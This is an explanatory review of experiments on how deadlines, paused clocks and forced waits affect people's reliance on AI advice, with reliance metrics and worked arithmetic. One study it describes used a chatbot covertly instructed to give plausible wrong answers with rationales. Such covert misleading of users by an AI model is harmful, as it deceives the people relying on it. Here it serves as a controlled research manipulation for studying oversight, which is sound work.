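# Human oversight of AI advice under time pressure: clocks, final choices and limits on consultation

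## What the experiments measure and which rules they vary

In human oversight of AI advice, an AI system recommends something and a person decides whether to act on it. For example, a chess program might recommend that a player with forty seconds left on the clock give up a bishop. The player suspects that the sacrifice fails, but checking it would use up most of the forty seconds, and the rules of chess do not let anyone take a move back. The player has to accept the suggestion, check it and have less time for later moves, or overrule the program on a hunch.

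People who oversee AI systems at work can be short of time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, which leaves under 15 seconds per answer. Many of them checked every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues call oversight effective when the overseer can detect faulty outputs and step in to prevent harm. Whether people can do this depends on the person, the AI and the rules of the task, which experimenters can vary to measure their effects. Experimenters need to choose their measures carefully, because a rule that makes people follow an AI more often can make their decisions better or worse.

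### The judge-advisor design

Most experiments in this field use some version of the judge-advisor design, which researchers usually trace to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The person, or "judge", first answers alone. The judge then sees an adviser's recommendation and answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), about 200 participants each read 16 hotel reviews. For each review, they judged whether it was genuine or fake, rated their confidence, and then saw the AI's verdict. Half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the verdict. Everyone could then revise their answer, and each correct decision earned 12 cents. Participants got no feedback on their accuracy during the 16 reviews.

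Recording a first answer before participants see the AI's advice lets researchers see what the advice changed. If the AI calls a review fake and the participant's final answer is also "fake", the participant may have changed their mind because of the AI or may have thought so all along. Researchers can't tell which from the final answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, 20 of which recorded a first answer.

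In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) object to asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's suggestion, because many real decisions include no such step and people may anchor on their first answer. Requiring a first answer is therefore a rule of the task as well as a way of measuring. Researchers who drop it can still sort trials by whether the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Such figures show how often people followed wrong advice, but not how many of those people would have been right on their own.

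The experiments need to measure what people do, because people's own reports of how much they rely on the AI are a weak guide to their behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance correlated at 0.425 with their actual agreement with the AI's recommendations, so it accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement between participants.

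### Overreliance, underreliance and correction

Reliance means following the AI's advice, whether or not it is right. Overreliance is following advice that is wrong or inferior. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right and would have improved the decision. Correction is rejecting or repairing a wrong suggestion so that the final choice is right.

When every answer is either right or wrong, the design can produce eight sequences:

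| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | good advice accepted | relative AI reliance, as a success |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | relative AI reliance, as a failure |
| right | wrong | right | correction | relative self-reliance, as a success |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | relative self-reliance, as a failure |
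| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance, in the broad sense | neither |
| wrong | wrong | right | correction | neither |
| right | right | right | confirmation | neither |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | neither |

The two ratios in the last column come from Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = (first wrong, AI right, final right) ÷ (all cases with first wrong, AI right)

relative self-reliance = (first right, AI wrong, final right) ÷ (all cases with first right, AI wrong)

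Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Low relative AI reliance indicates underreliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance indicates overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whom they relied on, and if the person changes it, "reliance" seems the wrong word.

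That second exclusion matters more for some tasks than for others. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that reliance research constrains the final answer to be either the person's or the AI's. This makes little difference when a hotel review has only two possible labels. But a chess player can reject both their own first idea and the program's, then find a third, better move, and neither ratio counts that correction.

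Many older advice experiments ask for a number, such as the distance between two cities, and there the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Someone who first guesses 100, hears 160 and settles on 130 has a weight of advice of 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero and the trial is excluded. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes this use of the design, in which the gap between the judge's first and final estimates shows how far the judge used the advice. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tend to favour their own view. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which covers 129 data sets and 17,296 people, judges moved 32%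 of the way towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones. The weight of advice measures only influence, so it would still be 0.5 in the example if the true distance were 95 and the move from 100 to 130 had made the estimate worse.

### A worked example

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with an AI's help, and their first answer differs from the AI's on 60 questions. The AI is right on 40 of these and the person on 20.

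| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers fixed by good advice (of 40) | 28 | 30 |
| Right first answers that survive bad advice (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Final answers that match the AI's (of 60) | 36 | 42 |
| Right final answers (of 60) | 40 | 38 |

The matches in the fifth row are the good advice accepted plus the bad advice accepted, 28 + 8 without the deadline and 30 + 12 with it. The deadline raises agreement with the AI from 60% to 70% of the disputed questions, while corrections fall by a third, from 12 to 8. A researcher who reported only how often people switched to the AI's answer would find more use of the AI, while accuracy alone would show a loss of two questions in 60, which might be dismissed as noise. Researchers need both ratios to see that people became slightly better at accepting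 good advice and much worse at resisting bad advice.

The sum of the two ratios gives a quick check on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches to the AI's answer at random in 70% of disputes will have a relative AI reliance of 0.70 and a relative self-reliance of 0.30. These add up to 1, as they would for any other percentage. In the invented example, the sum falls from 1.30 to 1.15, so the deadline has made people worse at telling good advice from bad, and also more compliant.

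The same check weakens Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the hotel-review results. Without explanations, participants had a relative self-reliance of 71.9% and a relative AI reliance of 29.6%, a sum barely above 1. They kept their first answer about 72% of the time when it was right and about 70% of the time when it was wrong. That looks more like stubbornness than the ability to recognise wrong advice, which Schemmer and colleagues inferred from the high self-reliance. With the highlighted words, the figures were 69.5% and 38.9%, a sum of 1.08, so the explanations may have helped a little.

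### How much people rely, and how well

Schoeffer and colleagues draw this distinction for experiments in which participants give no first answer. They separate the quantity of reliance, the share of recommendations a person follows, from its quality, how well the person chooses which ones to follow. If an AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no questions, a person who follows only those 7 recommendations gets a perfect score. A person who also follows 7, but picks all 3 wrong ones and only 4 right ones, scores 40%. Scores of 60% and 80% are also possible with the same amount of reliance.

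For someone who cannot tell good recommendations from bad, the expected score follows from the two shares:

final accuracy = (share followed × AI accuracy) + (share overridden × AI error rate)

At 70% and 70%, that is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%. This person would score higher, at 70%, by following the AI every time.

To beat the AI, a person must override more wrong recommendations than right ones, which limits how often they can override and still improve on its accuracy. An AI with 90% accuracy makes ten errors in 100 recommendations, so anyone who overrides 20 or more must reject at least as many right recommendations as wrong ones and cannot beat the AI, even if they catch every error. For an AI with 70% accuracy, the limit is 60 in 100. People can also do worse than the AI with few overrides if most of the recommendations they reject are right. In a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which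 Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people in one condition overrode only about 14 recommendations in 100, but 10 of those 14 had been right, so they finished six points below the AI working alone.

In a small sample, a person can outscore an AI by chance. If the AI gets seven of ten questions right and the person follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, the person will score higher than the AI about 18% of the time.

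### How often the AI is right

Whether extra reliance helps depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Suppose the two invented groups keep the same habits, but the AI is right in 90% of disputes instead of two thirds. Without the deadline, people now end up right in 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 69% of disputes. With the deadline, the figure is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 71.5%, so the more compliant group does better. If the AI is right in only half of disputes, the figures are 65% without the deadline and 57.5% with it, so the more compliant group does worse. The two groups do equally well when the AI is right in 80% of disputes.

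That percentage covers only disputes, and it can differ greatly from the percentage for all questions. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, each is right in half of their disputes. An expert overseer therefore loses more by deferring to a given AI than a novice does.

Many experiments make the AI wrong far more often than a usable product would be. The three studies that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed had AI accuracies of 57%, 59% and 67%. Schemmer and colleagues used a hotel-review classifier that was right 86% of the time on its test data, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. A high error rate is useful because it gives more chances to observe people correcting the AI, but it also distorts the apparent value of the advice. In the group without explanations, people's accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9%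 after it. If they had responded to advice in the same way when the classifier was right 86% of the time, correct advice would have fixed about 11 answers in 100 and wrong advice would have spoiled about 2, for a final accuracy near 65%. This rough extrapolation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, and that people would not adjust to a better adviser, which they probably would.

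A rule that lowers accuracy in the laboratory by making people more likely to follow the AI's advice might raise accuracy with a stronger AI. People would still correct fewer of the AI's errors, and this would matter wherever those rare errors are the most harmful ones. Accuracy can miss that harm because it weights all errors equally.

Researchers also dispute whether following bad advice is always a mistake. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks formal statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. Schemmer and colleagues themselves note that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, the best policy is to always follow the AI when it performs better than the person and never when it performs worse. The ratios describe outcomes rather than blame, so they count a person who follows a better AI into an undetectable error as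 overreliant on that question, even though no better policy was available.

### The rules

The experiments change six kinds of rule.

- A deadline limits the time for a decision. A soft deadline shows or rewards a target time, as when Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, paid a bonus only for correct answers within 30 seconds, and a hard one ends the trial.
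- A paused clock stops while the person thinks, reads the advice or consults the AI.
- The order of advice can be advice-first, where the AI's suggestion appears before the person has answered, or answer-first, where it appears only after the person has recorded an answer.
- Charges put a price, in money, points or time, on thinking longer or asking for help.
- A final choice is one that the rules do not allow the person to take back.
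- A consultation cap limits how many questions, turns or hints a person may take from the AI.

Some of these rules also affect the measurements. Under a cap or a charge, people choose when to consult the AI, presumably on the questions they find hardest, so the two ratios describe a selected set of cases. A hard deadline leaves some trials without a final answer, and the researcher has to decide whether to count those as errors. If the deadline also covers the first answer, more first answers may be wrong. The invented example held the 40 and the 20 fixed, but a real deadline can change both totals, and therefore the kinds of questions each ratio covers.

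## Deadlines and countdown clocks

A countdown clock can cut people off before they have finished checking AI advice. It can also make them anxious, and anxiety sometimes makes people worse at tasks they can normally manage, which psychologists call choking. Finally, it can make them rush decisions they had enough time to make. A longer limit helps someone who ran out of time, but it may do little for someone who answers after 10 of the 30 available seconds because they see the clock counting down.

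The effect probably also depends on what happens when the clock runs out. Under a soft deadline, a person who finds a question hard can finish late and give up the bonus. A hard deadline removes that choice. Some experiments mix the two, for example by accepting late answers but hiding the material that people need to answer well.

### Rushing before the deadline

Haduong and Smith recruited 302 people for a version of Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review task, with 24 reviews each and an AI that was again wrong about half of them. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes, in random order. In the baseline scheme, every correct answer earned 50 cents. In the timed scheme, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if it came within the 30-second soft deadline, and a visible timer counted down and then ran on into negative numbers. The third scheme had no time limit,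 and correct answers still earned 50 cents, but each wrong answer cost 80 cents. Someone who got 55% right, about the usual human score on this task, could expect to lose 8.5 cents per review under that scheme.

People took about 20 seconds per review in the timed scheme and about 30 seconds in the other two. Haduong and Smith conclude that participants in the timed scheme rushed, since they finished with ten seconds left on average.

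The averages alone don't show that the deadline made people rush reviews they would have finished in time anyway. Suppose that, with no deadline, someone spends 15 seconds on two thirds of the reviews and 60 seconds on the rest, for an average of 30. If a 30-second deadline cuts the long reviews short and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls to 20, and the hardest reviews lose half their time. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the distribution of review times. One participant said they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed cases but looked for typos and missing punctuation in the others. Rushing is therefore plausible, though probably not the whole explanation.

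About 100 people saw each type of explanation. One group got only the AI's verdict, another saw the words that had most influenced the verdict, and a third read a short justification by ChatGPT. Haduong and Smith had asked ChatGPT to explain why the review was genuine or fake, to match the AI's verdict, so it could produce a fluent case for either. The table shows how the two reliance ratios changed from the baseline scheme.

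| Explanation | Time limit: relative AI reliance | Time limit: relative self-reliance | Paying for errors: relative AI reliance | Paying for errors: relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | little change | lower | little change | 6% lower |
| Highlighted words | lower | lower | higher | no change |
| ChatGPT's justification | significantly lower | significantly lower | 5% lower | 8% lower |

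Haduong and Smith's table only partly supports their claim that time pressure made people rely more on the AI. Without explanations, people under time pressure accepted good advice about as often as before and bad advice more often, so they did rely on the AI more, and all of the increase was overreliance. With explanations, they rejected more good advice and accepted more bad advice. The first change lowers total reliance and the second raises it, so time pressure made these people worse at choosing when to follow the AI without clearly making them follow it more.

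These ratios are also noisy. The AI was right on four of the eight reviews in each scheme, and people's first answers were right only about half the time, so each person supplied about two cases for each ratio. The clearest results, for ChatGPT's justifications, remained significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028 for relative AI reliance and 0.009 for relative self-reliance). The effect on accuracy was small. The paper's table gives accuracy after advice as 52% in the timed scheme and 55% in the baseline. I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, because the table lists the same figures for all three explanation groups, while the text reports that ChatGPT's justifications raised accuracy significantly.

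When errors cost money, people spent 40% longer on their first answer than in the baseline scheme and 10% longer considering the advice, though these increases are hard to reconcile with the average of about 30 seconds that the paper gives for both schemes. Accuracy barely changed despite the extra time, and two of the three groups became worse at resisting wrong advice. Thinking longer may not help much on a task where most people do little better than chance. Haduong and Smith suggest slowing down the people who rely most on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues had found that this could help in timed decisions, but these results give some reason to doubt that it would work for hotel reviews.

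### A hard limit and an optional chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven problems that people can solve but often get wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short rationale.

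Their first study had no time limit, so it serves as a baseline. Of the 359 participants, 121 had no chatbot. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Accuracy was 45.8% without a chatbot, 71.0% when the available chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

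In the second study, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people a 30-second countdown on each problem and 257 others unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot on six problems and worked alone on one, which came at a random point in the sequence. This was a hard deadline, and a timeout counted as a wrong answer.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the problem without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
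| Opened the chat when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed a right answer after opening the chat | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer after opening the chat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy on all problems with a chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Accuracy of frequent users when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy of frequent users when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
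| Accuracy of people who used it once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |

The time limit did not increase reliance on the chatbot, although Shaw and Nave had expected it to. People followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the clock as without it, and opened the chat slightly less. Their accuracy when they worked alone fell by 14 points, and the share of right answers they followed fell by 13. They went from following right answers almost 6 points more often than wrong ones to following wrong answers 5 points more often, but the test for this change was inconclusive (p = 0.10).

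The timeouts complicate this result. A person who opens the chat, types a question and reads the reply may have no time left to enter an answer. If such trials counted as not following the AI, they would lower both follow rates in the timed group. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the timed trials with an open chat ended this way. In the trials they finished, people would then have followed 80% of the AI's wrong answers and 75% of its right ones, which would mean that the time limit did make people follow wrong answers more often. Timeouts would also help explain why people under the time limit so often failed to submit a right answer that the AI had just given them.

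Shaw and Nave also did not record participants' first answers before the chat, so someone who "followed" a wrong answer may have already reached it on their own. This is especially likely because the chatbot gave the wrong answers that come to mind first, and more than half of the people working alone got the problem wrong even without a clock.

Shaw and Nave describe the chatbot as a buffer against time pressure when it is right. Frequent users who received correct advice scored 71.3% under time pressure, compared with 46.9% for people working alone with unlimited time. These frequent users also lost fewer points under time pressure than people who rarely or never used the chatbot. But the groups depended on how often participants chose to open the chat, so they may have differed in other ways. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three of their studies, time pressure lowered scores by 13.5 points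 both on problems without a chatbot and on problems where the chatbot was right, so correct advice raised scores without clearly reducing the loss from time pressure.

Follow rates on this task can change a lot, so an insensitive measure doesn't fully explain the flat result for wrong answers. In a third study, with 450 people and no time limit, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every problem whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, against 20.0% for participants without money or feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and feedback together, so the study can't separate their effects. Since people in the hotel-review experiment slowed down for money but didn't get better at rejecting bad advice, I suspect feedback accounted for most of the difference, because people could learn from it that the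 chatbot could be wrong.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

One experiment with 28 pathology experts has produced three papers. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked whether experts favour advice that repeats their own mistakes. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted the correct judgments that were overturned by wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, estimated how much weight the experts gave to the AI. The papers share the same participants and images, so agreement between them is not replication.

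The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers had calculated that entering an estimate takes about seven seconds, but pilot participants found that too short, so the researchers used the average time of the fastest pilot participant instead. The system accepted late answers, but it blurred the image and the AI's advice after three quarters of the time, which left the experts about 7.5 seconds to see them clearly.

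Reliance rose from 0.49 without the clock to 0.55 with it, on a 0-to-1 scale similar to the weight of advice. (The 2026 analysis gives 0.48 and 0.54.) The difference is statistically significant but small. If an expert first estimated 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 50%, it would move the final answer from 39.8% to 41%.

Part of the rise may come from the measure, which, unlike the weight of advice, ignores direction:

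reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and ends at 30% has moved away from the advice, but still gets a reliance score of 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25. Any inconsistency between the two rounds counts as reliance, and people in a hurry are probably less consistent. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for direction. The AI's weight in the final estimate rose from 0.41 without the clock to 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. That supports a real shift towards the AI, although they compared the weights by eye, without a statistical test.

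In the confirmation-bias paper, the further the AI's figure lay from an expert's own mistaken estimate, the further the expert's final answer stayed from the AI's figure. The clock weakened this link from 0.65 to 0.56, which Rosbach and colleagues take as a sign that time pressure reduced confirmation bias. But if the final answer is a weighted average of the two estimates, the strength of the link is just the weight on the expert's own estimate, and its fall is the same shift towards the AI, calculated in another way.

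The shift did not lead experts to overturn more correct judgments. Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert's initial estimate was on the right side of that threshold and the final one, after wrong advice, was on the wrong side. There were 19 such cases among 280 estimates in each condition, with and without the clock. That rate of 7% understates the experts' vulnerability, because the 280 include images on which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the clock and 27.8 with it, which the papers describe as more severe automation bias. But with 19 cases in each condition and errors that varied widely, the difference of about 8 points has a standard error of roughly 6 and could easily be chance.

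Relying more on the AI may have been sensible. Without AI help, the clock increased the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points. With AI help, the error rose from 11.7 to 12.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people's own estimates become less accurate, they have good reason to give more weight to someone else's, and the experiment can't distinguish that adjustment from uncritical deference.

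### Four seconds to decide on an attack

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The participants acted as drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the moral scenarios, an attack endangered civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation, and the next trial began automatically if they ran out of time.

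Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the moral ones. Salatino and colleagues report an effect on attacks only for the type of scenario. The shorter time limit did reduce how responsible people felt, from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. AI advice reduced it more, from 75.2 without advice to 69.1 with it.

Salatino and colleagues predicted that time pressure would cause overreliance, and they treat the lower sense of responsibility as support for this. But the share of attacks doesn't measure how often people followed the AI. If it recommended attacking in half of the moral scenarios and holding back in the other half, people could follow it far more often under pressure without changing the total number of attacks. The moral scenarios also have no agreed right answer, so nobody can say which recommendations were wrong.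 The study shows that people felt slightly less responsible for hurried decisions, but not whether time pressure changed how much they relied on the AI.

### Earlier experiments with automated aids

Researchers studied time pressure with simpler automated aids well before chatbots. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that, in a simulated drone task, people who had to look for targets in a hurry depended more on the aid. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when reliability was low. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while people under time pressure complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. Both results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which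 deferring more to the AI helps only if it is right in enough of the cases where it and the person disagree.

Luggage screening did not show the same benefit. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images, either alone or with an aid that was highly reliable or less reliable. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of their two experiments, even with the highly reliable aid, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. When the advice came before people inspected the image themselves, the shorter limit hurt them as much with the aid as without it, but when the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit hurt only people working without an aid.

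A drop in accuracy under time pressure doesn't show whether people checked less or trusted the aid more. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured checking more directly by covering the X-ray and recording how much of it people uncovered with the mouse before deciding. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) used another search task and found that people searched less when they were short of time and also when they had an aid, so an aid can reduce checking even without time pressure. The aid did, however, reduce the harm from time pressure.

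Two further studies found that people relied more on automation under time pressure. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions and tightened the time requirements towards the end. Participants used the automation more often, but didn't significantly change how they solved the problem. Because the pressure always came late, practice or fatigue may also have contributed. The more recent *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports greater reliance when people judged whether two faces matched. The length of a time limit also matters. According to the paper, people without a deadline usually decide in 5 to 6 seconds, while targets at passport control are reportedly 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Officers have other things to do in that time, but a target of that length need not cut the comparison short.

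### Why the results differ

Some researchers are more confident than the evidence allows that time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of how much programmers rely on AI, cites the hotel-review and pathology experiments, among others, as "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. It then tests its measure by giving people either one hour or four hours for a coding task, assuming that a valid measure must be higher in the one-hour group.

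Time pressure made people less accurate on their own in the reasoning problems, the tumour estimates and the luggage screening. The results differed on whether hurried people follow the AI more, and how people got the advice might explain part of the difference.

| Task | Time limit | Getting the advice | Reliance under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 30 seconds, soft | appeared after a first answer | more wrong advice accepted, less right advice accepted in the groups with explanations |
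| Reasoning problems | 30 seconds, hard | open a chat, ask and read the reply | wrong answers followed about as often, right ones less |
| Tumour estimates | 10 seconds, with the image blurred early | already on the screen | slightly higher |
| Drone attacks | 4 seconds instead of 15, hard | appeared after the scenario | not reported |

Time pressure should make people rely more on advice that saves time and less on advice that takes time to get. Pathologists could read the AI's estimate at a glance, but people solving reasoning problems in Shaw and Nave's study had to spend part of their 30 seconds getting an answer from the chatbot. That difference would account for the higher reliance in pathology and the slightly lower use of the chat, and perhaps for the extra calls to the automation in strike planning. This is only an inference, since none of these experiments varied the effort of getting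 advice while holding the deadline fixed.

The experiments also used different measures. The pathology experiment could detect a shift of one percentage point in an estimate, but the effect on overturned judgments disappeared when the same data were reduced to a yes-or-no question about the 25% threshold. Experiments that record only which answer people chose could easily have missed an effect of that size.

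Expertise explains less of people's deference to AI under time pressure than one might expect. In the analysis by Rosbach and colleagues, each step up in pathologists' experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15, lowered reliance on the AI by 0.06, about as much as the clock raised it. They did not test whether the clock affected junior staff more. If inexperience were the main reason people defer under pressure, the clearest increases in reliance should appear among the crowdworkers judging hotel reviews, but the specialists moved towards the AI instead. This comparison is weak because the two groups also had different tasks, deadlines and measures of reliance.

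Nearly all of these experiments limit the time for each decision, while many real deadlines cover a whole batch. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists feel pressure from the number of specimens they must examine, not from a countdown on each one. A chess clock also limits the total time for many decisions, as did the time limit in Faas and colleagues' grading task. Someone with 100 seconds for ten images can spend 5 seconds on each of eight easy ones and 30 on each of the two that look suspicious. A ten-second countdown on each image allows the same total time but prevents this, and it takes the most time from the images where checking is most likely to catch an error.

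## Stopping the clock and imposing waits

Pausing the clock lets people check a suggestion without using up the time they have for the task. The chess player with forty seconds left could spend five minutes looking for a flaw in the suggested sacrifice and still have forty seconds for the remaining moves. Checking would still take effort and might be boring. It would also take five minutes of the player's day, and that kind of delay matters to an online worker paid a fixed fee.

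How much a pause helps depends on which steps it covers. Suppose someone has 30 seconds per question, the AI takes 8 seconds to respond and its advice takes 7 seconds to read. If the clock runs throughout, 15 seconds remain for thinking. If it stops while the AI responds, 23 seconds remain, and only reading reduces the time for thinking. If it also stops during reading, all 30 seconds remain, and if it stops during thinking as well, the deadline has no effect. Other rules drop the clock and advance the task only when everyone has acted. Some proposals for chess with advisers who may lie set separate time allowances, and at least one puzzle study keeps the clock running even while the AI moves.

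A clock that stops only during consultation may also encourage people to consult the AI, even when they don't want its advice, because they can think while it responds without using up their time.

No published experiment appears to compare a paused clock with a running one while people use AI advice, so any conclusion about the effect of pausing is an inference. The closest evidence comes from Shaw and Nave, who compared a 30-second limit with unlimited time. Pausing the clock during the chat would probably have prevented some of the timeouts in their study. It might not have made participants more sceptical, since those with unlimited time followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as those with 30 seconds.

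### A game that waits for its players

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) had people play Overcooked-AI, a game in which teammates share a kitchen and earn points by cooking and serving onion soup. Ten people each played with one AI teammate, and another 20 played in pairs with one AI teammate per pair. Each game lasted up to 400 steps and advanced only after every person and every AI had chosen an action, a rule called synchronous stepping. Sheng and Paleja used this rule so that the AI couldn't move faster than the humans just by choosing actions more quickly. The study was about coordination, and without the rule the scores would have partly measured speed.

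The rule let people think for as long as they liked before each step, but they seem to have rarely thought for long. A game typically took three to six minutes, or 0.45 to 0.9 seconds per step if it ran to the full 400. Many steps only involve walking to a counter, and there could have been a few long pauses despite the low average. But participants had reasons to hurry. Each played nine games in a session of about an hour and received the same $10 gift card, so slow players spent more time for the same pay. In pairs, anyone who stopped to think also kept the other person waiting.

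The AI in this study was a teammate and gave no advice, so the results don't show how synchronous stepping affects reliance. But the rule can hide differences in speed, because the score per game doesn't account for how long people take to play. In one kitchen, people playing alone with Sheng and Paleja's AI scored 251.4 points on average, 16% more than the 217.0 scored with an AI trained by an older method. If people had found the new AI's moves harder to interpret and their games had taken 16% longer, both AIs would have produced about the same number of points per minute.

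The same problem affects experiments on oversight. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to notice that an AI's suggestion is wrong, but the real system acts on it after five. The person would correct the error in an experiment with a paused clock, but would be 15 seconds too late in the real task. Pausing the clock can show whether people are able to recognise an error, but the resulting correction rate is probably higher than it would be in a task that never waits.

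### Thirty seconds before the suggestion

Unlike a pause, which lets people take more time, an imposed wait forces them to. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a 30-second wait as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", which are rules or prompts that interrupt quick judgments at the moment of decision and push people to reason. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose in medicine.

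For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation that listed four replacements and estimated the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. In one version of this design, the AI also stated its confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs gave the same explanation but changed how people reached it:

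- On demand: the suggestion appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
- Wait: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 199. Most of those excluded had kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block and one practice question at the start. The AI was wrong on three questions per block. The study took 15 minutes on average, or about 35 seconds per question, so a 30-second wait was long for this task.

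| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestion followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When people chose which ingredient to remove, the forcing designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. People using them still did much worse on these questions than people without an AI, and the designs didn't improve performance across all questions.

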